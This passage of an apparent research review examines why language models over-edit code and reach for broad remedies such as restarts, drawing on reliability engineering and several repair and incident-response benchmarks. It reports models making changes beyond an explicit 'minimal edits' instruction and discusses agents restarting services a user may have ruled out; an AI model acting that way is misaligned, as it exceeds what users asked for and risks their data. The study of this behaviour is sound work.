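Many people who run large computer systems favor broad repairs, which the four explanations mostly treat as a problem to account for. For more than twenty years, these operators have recommended restarting or replacing a failing component before anyone knows what is wrong with it. Some authors now apply the same reasoning to language models.

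### Restarting before diagnosing

In *Crash-Only Software*, Candea and Fox (2003) proposed building internet services whose components can be stopped only by crashing them and started only by running their recovery procedure. A restart puts the component back into a known state. The command that kills it comes from outside, so it works even if the component's own code is broken. The recovery code runs at every start, so it gets far more testing than code reserved for emergencies. Candea and Fox thought it acceptable to restart a component on suspicion alone, because leaving a faulty one running may do more harm than restarting a healthy one.

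*Microreboot*, by Candea, Kawamoto and colleagues, compared two remedies for faults injected into an auction site with 500 simulated users: restarting the whole server process, and a "microreboot" that restarts only the suspect component. The full restart took about 19 seconds, and an average of 3,917 requests failed. Microreboots took between 0.4 and 0.8 seconds, and an average of 78 requests failed. In a related test, 102 requests failed in the first second of waiting, so even one second of diagnosis lost more requests than a microreboot. The researchers calculated that microreboots would still lose fewer requests than full restarts if 98% of the alarms that triggered the microreboots were false.

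Their recovery program first restarted single components. If that didn't work, it restarted the whole application, then the server process, and finally the operating system. It called a human if nothing worked or the same failure kept returning. A microreboot is therefore a generic remedy but a fairly narrow one. The experiments support acting before diagnosing, but they also support starting with the smallest action, so they don't justify an agent rebuilding an environment before trying anything smaller.

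### Restoring service before finding the cause

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a chapter on site reliability engineering (the work of keeping large services running), gives similar advice. In a major outage, it tells engineers to get the system working as well as they can before looking for the root cause, even if their instinct is to find the cause first. They can, for example, send traffic to healthy machines or switch off some features. They should also save logs for the later investigation. If a bug is corrupting data, freezing the system may be better than keeping it running.

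A generic mitigation is an action that reduces the harm from many kinds of outage. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) recommends that every service have one or two ready. Responders can use them before they fully understand the cause, according to the publisher O'Reilly's summary of a talk Mace gave in 2019.

Unlike a repair, a mitigation doesn't have to remove the fault. Google's engineers treat the two as separate jobs and do both. A model that restarts a service and reports the fault as fixed has only mitigated it, unless the restart happened to remove the cause.

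### Replacing servers instead of mending them

Some operators go further and always replace servers rather than repair them. In *Trash Your Servers and Burn Your Code*, the programmer Chad Fowler (2013) described how old servers accumulate undocumented changes, such as when someone edits a settings file during an outage and means to record the change later. After years of this, nobody knows exactly what is on the machine, and every further repair is a risk. Fowler's team began building a new server for each change and throwing the old one away. If software built the server and nobody has touched it since, its configuration is known. O'Reilly's *An introduction to immutable infrastructure* credits Fowler with the term for this practice, "immutable infrastructure".

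In InfoQ's *Virtual Panel on Immutable Infrastructure*, Mark Burgess, who created the configuration tool CFEngine, objected to replacing a faulty server instead of repairing it. "Would you buy a new car because you have a flat tyre?" he asked. He argued that a server's state also depends on what happens after it starts, and that throwing the server away can destroy evidence of what caused the fault. Mitchell Hashimoto, another panelist, replied that the replacement will probably develop the same problem, which makes it easier to reproduce and study.

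Fowler admitted that replacing a server took longer than a quick fix on the running machine. When speed mattered, his team fixed the old server and then marked it for replacement. Rebuilding is therefore useful more for the known state it produces than for speed.

### Applying the advice to models

None of this advice was about language models. Candea and Fox were writing about recovery programs that follow a fixed policy, and the rest of the advice was for human engineers.

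*How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) extends the case for broad repairs to language models. Google's engineers have a closed list of standard mitigations, including draining traffic, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity. The article, published by Google Cloud, calls matching the symptoms to an item on this list "a perfect task for an LLM". If so, the model is supposed to choose a common remedy from the symptoms. But people drew up the list, a human supervises the model, and engineers look for the underlying bug once users are happy. The incident in the article was also simulated, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how often the model chooses well.

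Google is more cautious about agents that act alone. Its *AI in SRE* warns that a wrong action by an AI agent can cause damage more widely and much faster than one by a human operator.

### What a restart costs on average

An invented example shows why operators restart first. A service is down, and a restart takes 2 minutes and cures 70% of its faults. A diagnosis takes 30 minutes and always leads to an immediate repair. Diagnosing first therefore costs 30 minutes of downtime. Restarting first costs 2 minutes, plus another 30 in the 30% of cases where the restart fails:

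$$2 + 0.3 \times 30 = 11 \text{ minutes}.$$

If a restart takes 2 minutes and a diagnosis takes 30, restarting first saves time on average whenever it fixes more than about 7% of faults. It can be worthwhile even if it erases useful logs. If restarts fix 70% of faults, the later diagnosis would have to take more than 93 minutes, instead of 30, to cancel the benefit.

Now suppose each restart has a 1% chance of losing data. A sudden restart can wipe recent changes from memory before the program writes them to disk. If losing the data is as bad as $L$ minutes of downtime, the expected harm from restarting first is equivalent to $11 + 0.01L$ minutes of downtime.

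| Risk to data | Restart first | Diagnose first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 minutes | 30 minutes | Restart |
| 1% chance of a loss as bad as 4 hours of downtime | 13.4 minutes | 30 minutes | Restart |
| 1% chance of a loss as bad as 3 days of downtime | 54.2 minutes | 30 minutes | Diagnose |

The two choices are equally good when $L$ is 1,900 minutes, or about 32 hours. Losing a few abandoned shopping carts is far less harmful than that, but losing a day of customers' orders could easily be worse.

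Whether to restart first also depends on how long diagnosis takes, and an agent may read logs much faster than a person. If the agent could find the fault in 3 minutes, restarting first would take 2.9 minutes on average, a saving of only 0.1 minute. A 1% chance of a data loss as bad as 10 minutes of downtime would cancel that saving. Advice that suits a person who needs half an hour to find a fault may therefore be wrong for a fast agent working on the same system.

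### Large code edits that are valid fixes

The contrary view is that some large code edits are good repairs that a benchmark wrongly counts as excessive. In the audit by Zhu and colleagues, a single annotator judged all 100 repairs and found that 79 contained unnecessary edits, 17 were valid alternative fixes and 4 were unclear. Unnecessary edits therefore appeared in 82.3% of the 96 decided cases (95% confidence interval 73.5% to 88.6%).

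The 17 valid fixes give limited support to broad repairs, because the researchers describe them as alternative local fixes. They show that the measure sometimes penalizes a different small repair, not that a rewrite was needed. The known repair also isn't always the smallest one. In the researchers' training experiments, 8.5% of correct repairs to unfamiliar types of fault changed fewer tokens than the known repair.

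The benchmark could hardly have turned up many justified rewrites, because the researchers deliberately kept its faults small and excluded tasks that call for restructuring. In a real project, a fault may come from a poor design that a one-line fix would leave in place. An audit of repairs to such faults could find a larger share of justified rewrites.

### Regenerating code instead of editing it

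Chad Fowler has directly defended rewrites by models since December 2025. In *Immutable Infrastructure, Immutable Code*, he compares editing code in place to changing settings on a live server. Each edit relies on the programmer understanding the rest of the system, and AI produces code faster than people can understand it. Since generating code now takes little effort, Fowler would replace a component whenever a model can regenerate it from its specification. People would then need to understand what the component must do, but not how it does it.

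The argument holds only if the interfaces, tests, monitoring and data all survive the replacement. Fowler (2026), in *The Phoenix Architecture*, adds that regeneration works for a component but not for a whole application. These sources are essays based on experience with servers, and they report no comparison of regenerated and edited code.

In *Fragments*, another software author, Martin Fowler (2026), retells a story that suggests very large replacements are at least feasible. A group he does not name used language models to copy the behavior of a COBOL compiler in Rust, a newer programming language, and produced 70,000 lines in three days. He adds that good regression tests, which check that existing behavior has not changed, are extremely valuable. The old compiler worked, so it could supply the right answers for the tests, which a faulty function can't do for its own replacement.

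Some, but not all, of the over-editing that Zhu and colleagues measured would be acceptable under Chad Fowler's conditions. Their prompt included a specification, so a model that solved the task again and kept the same outputs did roughly what Fowler recommends. But about a third of the largest repairs changed the function's outputs or side effects, which breaks his rule that interfaces must stay the same.

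Old code may also contain knowledge that isn't in any specification. In the December essay, Chad Fowler dismisses knowledge that exists only in the code as "risk". But in a later post, *The Implementation Remembers*, he writes that the input checks, retries and time limits in mature systems reflect lessons that were never written down. A rewrite can easily lose these lessons. For example, the model that Ke and colleagues trained replaced a rounding function and dropped its handling of empty input.

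### Where the argument breaks down

Restarts and rebuilds are safest when the component stores nothing important. Candea and colleagues also injected wrong but plausible data, for example by swapping two users' identifiers. A restart got the service running again, but in several cases someone still had to correct the database by hand. Replacing a database server is riskier because it may destroy the data, and Fowler's own team treated its databases as an exception.

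A broad restart interrupts every service that depends on the restarted component, but a narrow one can leave a shared resource in a bad state. In an example that Candea and colleagues admit is contrived, one component locks part of a database and shares its connection with a second component. Restarting only the first leaves the connection open and the lock in place until the database session times out, while restarting the whole process releases the lock immediately. An operator therefore has to know what is shared before choosing how much to restart, but the agents in UnderSpecBench barely changed their behavior when the user told them that a system was shared.

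A restart can help even when the cause persists. If a program slowly leaks memory, a restart frees the memory and may keep the program running for hours or days while someone looks for the leak. Candea and colleagues reported that some of the largest American financial companies restarted their servers every day for this reason. A restart does not help, even temporarily, when the cause lies outside the service, as with the broken DNS rule.

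For code, the case for a broad repair depends largely on whether someone must read the change. Fowler's case for regeneration assumes that people can rely on tests instead of studying each new version. Many teams still require a person to approve every edit, and the model's speed doesn't help a reviewer who expected to check one line and receives 60.

Finally, the user may have ruled out the remedy. If someone writes "I've already restarted it", the incident is one of the 30% that a restart doesn't cure. Another restart would probably just add 2 minutes to the 30 that diagnosis takes. A user who forbids a restart without giving a reason may know about unsaved data or a customer's running job that the agent can't see. In that case, the agent probably underestimates the harm a restart would do, however often restarts have worked before.

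## Is an instruction to change little enough?

If models over-edited only because requests were vague or because they misread them, a clear instruction to change as little as possible would stop the over-editing. Two studies from 2026 test this on code. In one, the researchers compared models' edits with and without such an instruction. In the other, they gave every model the instruction and measured how much over-editing remained.

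### One added clause

Zhu and colleagues gave models the same 400 faulty functions with two versions of the request. The first ended "Fix and complete my function", and the second differed only in adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible". They compared the two versions in 50 settings, each pairing one model with one level of reasoning.

The average excess edit distance fell from 0.195 to 0.131, and it fell in all 50 settings. In a function of average length, about 110 tokens, that is roughly 14 tokens of needless change instead of 21. The average pass rate rose by 2.3 percentage points, to 83.7%, possibly because a model that rewrites less has fewer chances to break working code.

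About two-thirds of the excess remained, however, and some models responded far more than others. These seven ran without extended reasoning.

| Model | Excess, plain request | Excess with the clause | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5 | 0.097 | 0.041 | 57% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.299 | 0.157 | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.129 | 0.082 | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.310 | 0.214 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.070 | 0.056 | 21% |
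| GPT-5.4 | 0.327 | 0.285 | 13% |
| Qwen3 235B (2507 version) | 0.304 | 0.296 | 2% |

The instruction to change little made every model's edits smaller but did not narrow the relative differences between models. Across all 50 settings, the largest excess was about seven times the smallest without the instruction and nine times with it. GPT-5.5's excess fell by nearly half, but it was still more than twice that of Claude Opus 4.7 without the instruction.

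The clause is fairly mild, and Zhu and colleagues tried stronger wordings on one open model, Qwen3-14B.

| Instruction to Qwen3-14B | Excess | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.123 | 79.0% |
| Keep as much of the original as possible | 0.074 | 80.3% |
| Locate the fault, then fix it | 0.050 | 81.3% |
| Make the smallest possible patch | 0.035 | 80.8% |
| Change at most three lines | 0.024 | 79.3% |

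The three-line limit removed about four-fifths of the excess. The two-thirds of the excess that remained in the main experiment therefore reflects one particular wording of the instruction, and better instructions might do more for other models too. But a three-line limit suits this benchmark unusually well because none of its known repairs touches more than two lines, and a user who hasn't yet found the fault can't know what limit to set.

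### Faults with a known repair

The prompt in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, first released in April 2026 and later revised, is stricter than the added clause. It reads "ONLY fix the bugs. Make minimal edits." It also forbids writing a new solution from the problem description, reformatting correct lines and changing comments, so it would be hard to interpret as a request for more robust code.

Chai and colleagues started with correct Python programs from two public collections, BigCodeBench and LiveCodeBench. For each program they randomly chose whether to add, delete or change a line, what category of fault to create, and which lines were eligible. A language model then wrote the fault. They did this 20 times per program and kept only the versions that failed the tests.

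To make harder tasks, they combined up to four of these faults in one program, at least three lines apart so that fixing one would be unlikely to affect another. Judging from a manual check, faults interfered with one another in about 1.65% of cases. The researchers ended up with 7,589 faulty programs and removed 1,838 that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. The remaining 5,751 form the main test.

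Scoring each fault separately gives a model credit for part of a repair. Suppose a program has two one-line faults, and the model fixes the first, gets the second wrong and changes six lines in total. The finished program fails its tests, so the model gets no credit under the pass rate. When the evaluator swaps the model's edits into the reference repair one at a time, the program with the first edit passes and the one with the second fails. Recall is therefore 1/2, and strict precision is 1/6.

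The evaluator must match the model's edits to the faults before it can swap anything. An edit identical to the reference correction counts without further testing. For each remaining fault, the evaluator looks first for an edit that covers the start of the faulty code, then for one with the same surrounding lines, and finally for the same change made elsewhere in the program. A repair that both moves and rewrites the code can fail all of these checks and lose credit even though it works.

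### Similar pass rates, different precision

The first nine models all received the instruction to edit minimally.

| Model | Pass rate | Edit precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 79.0% | 45.0% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.1% | 71.4% | 83.5% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 76.1% | 39.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.7% | 71.8% | 81.4% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.0% | 51.7% | 75.6% |
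| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 71.4% | 48.4% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 70.3% | 65.8% | 77.2% |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 64.8% | 56.6% | 72.7% |
| Grok Code Fast | 58.3% | 54.6% | 66.5% |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had nearly the same pass rate, but their precision differed by 32 points. DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking ranked first in pass rate but eighth in precision, and Qwen3-Coder ranked seventh in pass rate but third in precision. The rank correlation between pass rate and precision is −0.2. With only nine models, that is no evidence of a relationship in either direction.

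Faults that a model fails to fix also lower its precision. Dividing precision by recall, as before, gives a rough estimate of precision on the faults each model did fix, which is about 55% for GPT-5.1-Codex and 88% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both estimates are higher than the models' overall precision, and the gap between them is just as wide.

Chai and colleagues also removed the instruction for a sample of 500 programs, and precision fell for every model they tried. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 40 points, Claude Sonnet 4.5 dropped below 60%, and GPT-5.1-Codex scored below 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro evidently over-edits heavily by default but follows an instruction not to. GPT-5.1-Codex also improved considerably with the instruction but still had the lowest precision of the nine models.

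To see what kinds of over-editing persisted despite the instruction, the researchers then inspected a sample of repairs that passed the tests and fixed every fault but changed more than necessary.

| What lowered the precision | Share of these repairs |
|---|---|
| Changes to code that was already correct | 66.8% |
| A correct fix that was longer than necessary | 13.7% |
| Redundant checks | 9.8% |
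| A complete rewrite | 7.8% |
| A fix for a real fault that the reference program still contained | 1.9% |

The changes to correct code were typically renamed variables, reordered statements or altered control flow. Redundant checks were much rarer than in the study by Zhu and colleagues, where models given the plain request added defensive code in 34.4% of even their moderately over-edited repairs. The two studies used different models and categories, so the comparison is loose. An instruction to change little may plausibly remove most of the defensive code, which is the kind of over-editing that a misread request best explains, but do less to stop models from rewriting nearby lines.

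### Further attempts and more specific help

A model that answers once, without running anything, might rewrite extra lines in case its diagnosis is wrong. Chai and colleagues therefore let models revise failed repairs up to three times. In one version the models saw only their earlier attempts, and in another they also saw the tests and error messages. Both versions raised the pass rate and recall, but precision mostly stayed the same or fell, and it was often lower when the models saw the tests and error messages. Claude Code, which could also use them, reached a precision of only about 50%.

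The revision process may partly explain this. A failed test could lead the model to change more code, but the revisions stopped once the tests passed, so the model never had to remove unnecessary changes from a working repair.

Goel and colleagues tried that step on real Python projects by asking agents to audit their own finished changes. About 66% of the code the agents flagged was unnecessary, but they found only 36% of all the unnecessary code. Like the preservation clause, a direct request to clean up left most of the excess in place.

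Adding more specific guidance to the instruction can improve precision further. Zhan and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to edit precisely, then added its written reasoning to larger models' prompts, which already included the instruction to edit minimally. Precision rose by 4.6 points for GPT-5.6 Sol and 12.4 points for Qwen3.8-Max, while their pass rates moved by about a point. The researchers think the added reasoning helps because it identifies the faulty line and includes a judgment of whether each edit is worth making.

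In the deletion experiments, too, giving models the exact lines helped far more than telling them to delete code. "Make minimal edits" specifies how much to change but not where. A model that has not pinpointed the fault may therefore change several candidate lines even though it interprets the instruction correctly.

### Newer models

Precision has improved in newer models, but it is still lower than their pass rates. In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues tested four recent models on 1,205 of the single-line programs, again instructing them to edit minimally. The revised benchmark also has 484 programs with multi-line faults. Of these, 256 were in an earlier version of *Precise Debugging Benchmark*, and the other 228 come from real projects, in files of up to 1,222 lines.

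| Model | Faults | Pass rate | Edit precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Single-line | 86.1% | 61.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Single-line | 82.0% | 53.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Single-line | 76.1% | 57.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | Single-line | 75.3% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Multi-line | 85.1% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | Multi-line | 84.3% | 60.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Multi-line | 75.8% | 77.8% |

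The two sets differ in difficulty and in how many extra lines the evaluator allows, so only rows with the same type of fault are comparable. The 1,205 programs are also a subset of the original 5,751, so comparisons with the April results are approximate. Even so, a score well above 61.5% is possible on these programs, since a 27-billion-parameter model that Zhan and colleagues trained for precise edits reached 79.2%.

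The multi-line set shows progress more clearly because older models were also tested on it. Precision rose from 37.1% with GPT-5.1-Codex to 60.9% with GPT-5.5, and from 58.3% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 77.8% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 still trails Gemini 3.1 Pro by 17 points, although the two are within a point of each other on pass rate and within three on recall. Claude Opus 4.7 may have had an advantage because it wrote the faults in the real projects, but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which wrote none, matched its precision.

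Goel and colleagues tested even newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, on whole projects. On SWE-bench Verified, they found almost no correlation (−0.10) between the share of tasks a model solved and the share of its code that was necessary. On DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks that mostly involve building new features, the correlation was −0.59, so models that solved more tasks tended to write a larger share of unnecessary code.

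Instructions also help when a program needs no repair. Zhan and colleagues replaced their usual prompt, which describes every program as faulty, with one that told the model to check for a fault first and return the code unchanged if it found none. The share of correct programs left unchanged rose from 39.7% to 74.0% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and from 22.1% to 48.7% for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The false description had clearly caused many of the needless edits, but Qwen3.8-Flash-Next still changed about half of the correct programs under the new prompt.

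### Injected faults, short programs and maintainers' wishes

Both benchmarks rely mainly on faults that researchers inserted, which may differ from the faults programmers make. To check, Chai and colleagues asked experienced Python programmers to say whether each of 200 faults was natural or injected. Half came from their own benchmark and half from DebugBench, an older collection. The programmers were right 55% of the time, which is not significantly better than guessing. But Chai and colleagues describe DebugBench as synthetic, so the result doesn't show that the faults in their own benchmark resemble natural ones.

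The researchers also tested three models on 40 DebugBench programs. GPT-5.1-Codex had the highest pass rate (90.0%) but again the lowest precision (61.9%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 87.5% with a precision of 78.4%. The gap in precision between these two models was about half as wide as in the main test. The scores also depend on which programs the researchers keep. Before they removed the easiest programs from the main test, GPT-5.1-Codex had a precision of 50.3% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 78.1%.

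Most of the programs are short, and precision fell as they got longer. Instructions may also have less effect on large projects. Goel and colleagues cite work by Luo and colleagues in which prompts asking for minimal changes barely helped there. The gains from the preservation clause, measured on functions of about ten lines, may therefore be larger than a programmer would see in everyday work.

A maintainer may not want the smallest repair either. The few models that fixed an unnoticed fault in the reference program lost precision for it, though many maintainers would welcome the fix. Someone responsible for the code might also prefer to replace a fragile design than to correct one line of it. This objection is weaker here than against the benchmark with the plain request, because this prompt explicitly asked for minimal edits, so a model that made a larger change departed from its instructions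 even if the change was good.

### What separates equally capable models

Misread and vague requests cause some over-editing, since the preservation clause reduced it in every setting. But they can't explain why GPT-5.1-Codex edited so differently from Claude Sonnet 4.5, or GPT-5.5 from Gemini 3.1 Pro, when both models in each pair received the same clear request and the same programs. A difference in overall repair ability can't explain it either, because the models in each pair had nearly equal pass rates.

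A model may also over-edit because it saw the original program in training and reproduces it instead of repairing the code. Chai and colleagues tested this by rewriting the reference programs so that they worked the same way but looked different, and then inserting faults. Average precision rose only from 73.0% to about 76%, so memorized solutions probably account for little of the over-editing.

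The remaining differences most likely come from how each company trained its models. Post-training is the more likely cause, since the models share much of their public pre-training text, although companies' private data could also matter. We can't tell from the benchmarks which part of post-training is responsible. A unit-test reward, raters who like thorough answers and weak training in following restrictions could all produce low precision.

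The results suggest that a model's default edits and its response to an instruction can change separately. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 over-edited by almost the same amount with the plain request, but adding the preservation clause reduced the excess by 31% for GPT-4.1 and 48% for GPT-5.5. A company's newer models can therefore get better at keeping repairs small on request while still over-editing just as much for users who don't ask.

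## Do models find the cause and still choose the wrong remedy?

Code repair benchmarks can't easily separate a wrong diagnosis from a poor choice of remedy, because most require only a corrected program. In operations, researchers can score the diagnosis and the remedy separately, or tell the model the cause and see which remedy it chooses.

### Diagnosis and action in R2Act

Qi and colleagues took the first approach in R2Act, their benchmark of 302 incidents. They ran Online Boutique, Google's demonstration shop, on Kubernetes and used Chaos Mesh, a fault-injection tool, to cause one of eight types of fault in one of six services. For each incident, a model receives logs (about 42,000 lines on average), Kubernetes events and performance measurements. It names the faulty service and the type of fault, then proposes a plan.

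The plan must use one of seven operations: restart the service, run more copies of it (scaling out), roll back the deployment, raise the memory limit, roll back the configuration, repair DNS or another dependency, or do nothing. The five models below did best when software retrieved related material and added it to the prompt.

| Model, with retrieval | Right service | Valid operation | Recovery validity | Invalid plans after a correct diagnosis |
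|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 99.7% | 72.2% | 60.3% | 39.5% |
| DeepSeek | 91.4% | 83.8% | 53.0% | 43.5% |
| Kimi | 99.0% | 56.6% | 51.7% | 47.8% |
| Qwen | 99.0% | 71.9% | 48.3% | 50.0% |
| MiniMax | 98.3% | 43.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |

The last column covers only incidents in which the model correctly identified both the service and the fault type. Between two-fifths and three-fifths of the plans for these incidents were still invalid, so the models often chose a bad remedy after finding the cause.

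However, "finding the cause" has a fairly loose meaning here. A model can correctly report an HTTP fault in the cart service without knowing which route to restore. Some diagnoses are even vaguer. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which asks models to explain cloud incidents from written reports, includes an example in which a change to a load balancer had broken file uploads. The model blamed a generic "backend service, API, or database" issue, which doesn't give enough detail to derive a narrow repair.

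More evidence about the incident did not always lead to better plans. When Qi and colleagues added events and measurements to the logs, DeepSeek's accuracy in naming the service rose from 85.7% to 94.1%, but its recovery validity stayed between 54% and 55%. Retrieval raised GLM's share of valid operations from 32.1% to 72.2%, even though GLM named the right service in 99.7% of incidents with or without it. The retrieved material may have shown GLM which remedies suit which faults, or only which answers the benchmark accepts.

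### A fixed table does as well as the best model

To test how often a correct diagnosis is enough to produce a valid repair plan, Qi and colleagues wrote a table with one remedy for each type of fault and applied it to the true diagnoses. The table produced valid plans for 59.9% of incidents. GLM, the best of the five models, reached 60.5% on the incidents it had diagnosed correctly. It had thousands of log lines to help it adapt the remedy to the incident, yet it did only about as well as the table, which used only the service and the fault type.

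The table also worked well with poor diagnoses. Naive Bayes, a simple statistical classifier trained on other incidents from the benchmark, got both the service and the fault type right only 43.4% of the time. With remedies taken from the table, its recovery validity was 46.7%, compared with 36.8% for MiniMax.

### Results by type of fault

The models' success depended heavily on which remedy the fault required. Each range below runs from the worst to the best of the five models.

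| Fault | Incidents | Valid remedy | Right service | Recovery validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPU saturation | 36 | Scale out | 100% | 100% |
| Pod failure | 36 | Restart | 97–100% | 92–100% |
| Network delay | 13 | Restart | 100% | 92–100% |
| HTTP abort | 39 | Roll back configuration | 82–100% | 33–100% |
| HTTP error | 48 | Roll back configuration | 85–98% | 15–75% |
| Memory pressure | 34 | Raise memory limit | 97–100% | 29–65% |
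| DNS fault | 48 | Repair name resolution | 88–100% | 0% |
| DNS returning random results | 48 | Repair name resolution | 92–100% | 0% |

Models were nearly perfect when restarting or adding copies fixed the fault, and much less reliable when the fault needed a more specific fix. The frequency argument predicts this, since restarting and adding copies are common remedies for many faults. Qi and colleagues also attribute the successes to "common operational routines".

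But the two kinds of DNS fault account for 480 of the five models' 755 invalid plans, because they make up 96 of the 302 incidents and every model failed all of them. On the other 206 incidents, recovery validity ranged from 54% for MiniMax to 88% for GLM. Whether models have a general weakness in choosing remedies therefore depends partly on why all the DNS plans were invalid.

### Did the models fall back on restarts?

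None of the five models restarted the faulty service every time. A model that did would be nearly perfect on pod failures and network delays and fail everything else. A restart is the valid operation in only 49 incidents (16%), and even MiniMax chose a valid operation in 131, so it must have correctly chosen something other than a restart at least 82 times. The perfect scores on CPU saturation also show that the models could tell when to scale out.

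Restarts could still be common among the mistakes. Qi and colleagues attribute 67.9% of the invalid plans (513) to a wrong operation, 29.7% to a plausible operation with an invalid plan structure, and the rest to a wrong target or no action. They do not report how many of the 513 wrong operations were restarts. Scaling out or rolling back the deployment in response to a DNS fault would also count toward that total.

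The published totals limit how many DNS plans could have had the wrong operation. GLM chose a valid operation in 218 incidents and produced a valid plan in 182, so 36 of its plans failed despite a valid operation. Even if all 36 were for DNS faults, the other 60 of its 96 DNS plans must have had the wrong operation or none. GLM made that error 84 times across the whole benchmark, so the number for DNS faults is between 60 and 84. The same calculation for each model gives these ranges.

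| Model | DNS plans with a wrong or missing operation, out of 96 |
|---|---|
| Kimi | 81 to 96 |
| MiniMax | 76 to 96 |
| GLM | 60 to 84 |
| Qwen | 25 to 85 |
| DeepSeek | 3 to 49 |

Kimi, MiniMax and GLM usually chose the wrong kind of action for DNS faults, as the restart explanation predicts. DeepSeek chose the valid operation at least 47 times but still failed every time. Qi and colleagues say that Qwen's DNS plans often left out the dependency that the repair should apply to. Such a plan is incomplete rather than generic. All five models scored exactly zero, which also suggests a shared obstacle, perhaps a required field that none of them filled in as the benchmark expected.

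The researchers then replayed Qwen's plans on a live cluster. They recreated each fault, carried out the plan and checked the shop's health within 75 seconds. All 146 valid plans restored service. But a plan counted as a recovery only if it was also on the list of valid plans, so the replay doesn't show whether some of the rejected restarts would have worked. Qwen had no valid plan for any DNS fault, so the replay didn't test the approved DNS repair either. A 75-second check also can't show whether a repair lasts. *Incident-Arena* (2026) examines this by checking again under sustained load.

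Another objection concerns how the researchers created the faults. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) argue in *SREGym* that tools like Chaos Mesh produce symptoms rather than defects, so the only real remedy is to stop the tool. They don't mention R2Act, but the objection fits it well. In Qi and colleagues' example of a DNS incident, Chaos Mesh made name lookups fail for 120 seconds, so the shop may have had no faulty setting for a model to find and correct.

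### Telling the model the cause

*MicroRemed* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) gives each model the name of the failed service and the type of fault, so the model doesn't have to diagnose the problem. The model then writes an Ansible playbook, a script that describes changes to a system. The benchmark runs the playbook and checks for that particular fault, for example by looking at the affected service's CPU use after a CPU fault.

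Qwen3-Plus, the best of the nine models, repaired 30.3% of the faults with a single script and 38.9% when it could inspect the system first and try once more after a failure. Learning that a remedy had failed helped the model more than inspecting the system beforehand. Removing the second try lowered its accuracy by an average of 7.2 percentage points, while removing the inspection lowered it by only 1.6.

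The low scores confirm that knowing the cause isn't enough, but they don't separate wrong remedies from other failures. A model can choose the right action but write a script that doesn't run, and Zhang and colleagues also counted an attempt as a failure if the model thought for more than five minutes. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier.

The benchmark is also a poor test of whether models restart by default, because its prompt says that restarts "should not be considered a primary strategy". That instruction may have affected the results. With a single script, the models almost never repaired a pod failure, the fault that R2Act's models fixed most easily by restarting.

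One repair shows how hard it can be to say which remedy is right. The fault was CPU saturation in a news service with one running copy. The model first raised the number of copies to three, which is the valid answer for CPU saturation in R2Act. This failed because the benchmark had overloaded one specific pod, and adding others did not relieve it. On its second try, the model doubled the service's CPU limit and restarted its pods. The check then passed, and Zhang and colleagues credit the higher limit and the restart together. Since the fault was tied to one pod, replacing that pod may have been enough.

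The first attempt was therefore a reasonable remedy for the given diagnosis. "CPU saturation in the news service" could result from too many customers or from one runaway process, and running more copies of the service would relieve only the first. A model has to find out for itself which cause applies, but a benchmark that accepts only one remedy for each fault type cannot reward it for checking.

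### Agents that can see whether a remedy worked

R2Act accepts one plan per incident, whereas a working agent can try a remedy, watch the result and try another. Clark and colleagues tested such agents on 90 problems in live systems. Each agent submitted a diagnosis, then tried to mitigate the failure. A program checked whether the fault was gone and the system was healthy. The ranges cover runs with and without unrelated background disturbances.

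| Agent and model | Mitigated after a correct diagnosis | Mitigated after a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Stratus, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77–89% | 44–62% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84–86% | 54–60% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 76–78% | 35–39% |
| Stratus, Kimi K2.5 | 68–70% | 22–25% |

The gap after a correct diagnosis is much smaller here than in R2Act. Claude Code failed to mitigate about 15% of the problems it had diagnosed correctly, compared with the 39.5% of invalid plans from R2Act's best model. Newer models probably explain part of the difference. Retries probably explain some of it too, since Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.88 attempts after a correct diagnosis and 3.82 after a wrong one.

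The second column shows cases where agents found a working remedy without the right cause, the opposite of the problem in R2Act. Clark and colleagues saw some agents correct their diagnosis after the failure persisted. Others matched a familiar symptom to an action that happened to work, without understanding the fault. Matching symptoms this way is how a generic remedy is supposed to work, and it succeeded often enough to explain why an agent might keep using one.

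Claude Code and Codex often restarted services. The `kubectl rollout` command, which Clark and colleagues describe as restarting deployments, accounted for 29–40% of their changes. Stratus tended to edit settings directly, even when it ran on the same Claude model as Claude Code, so the software around a model affects its choice of action. The agents may not have relied on restarts as the cure, though, because operators commonly restart a service after correcting its configuration to load the new values, and `kubectl rollout` can also return a service to its previous version.

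A smaller test also found a modest gap between correct diagnoses and usable fixes. *ARGUS* (Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner, 2026) tested a read-only assistant running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on ten Kubernetes faults. Raters judged eight of its diagnoses fully correct, and seven of those came with a fix that an engineer could carry out as written. For the eighth, a missing software image, the assistant proposed searching a registry that didn't host the image. Nobody ran the fixes, so some of the seven might not have worked. All six engineers interviewed for the study relied on the diagnoses but questioned the recommended fixes.

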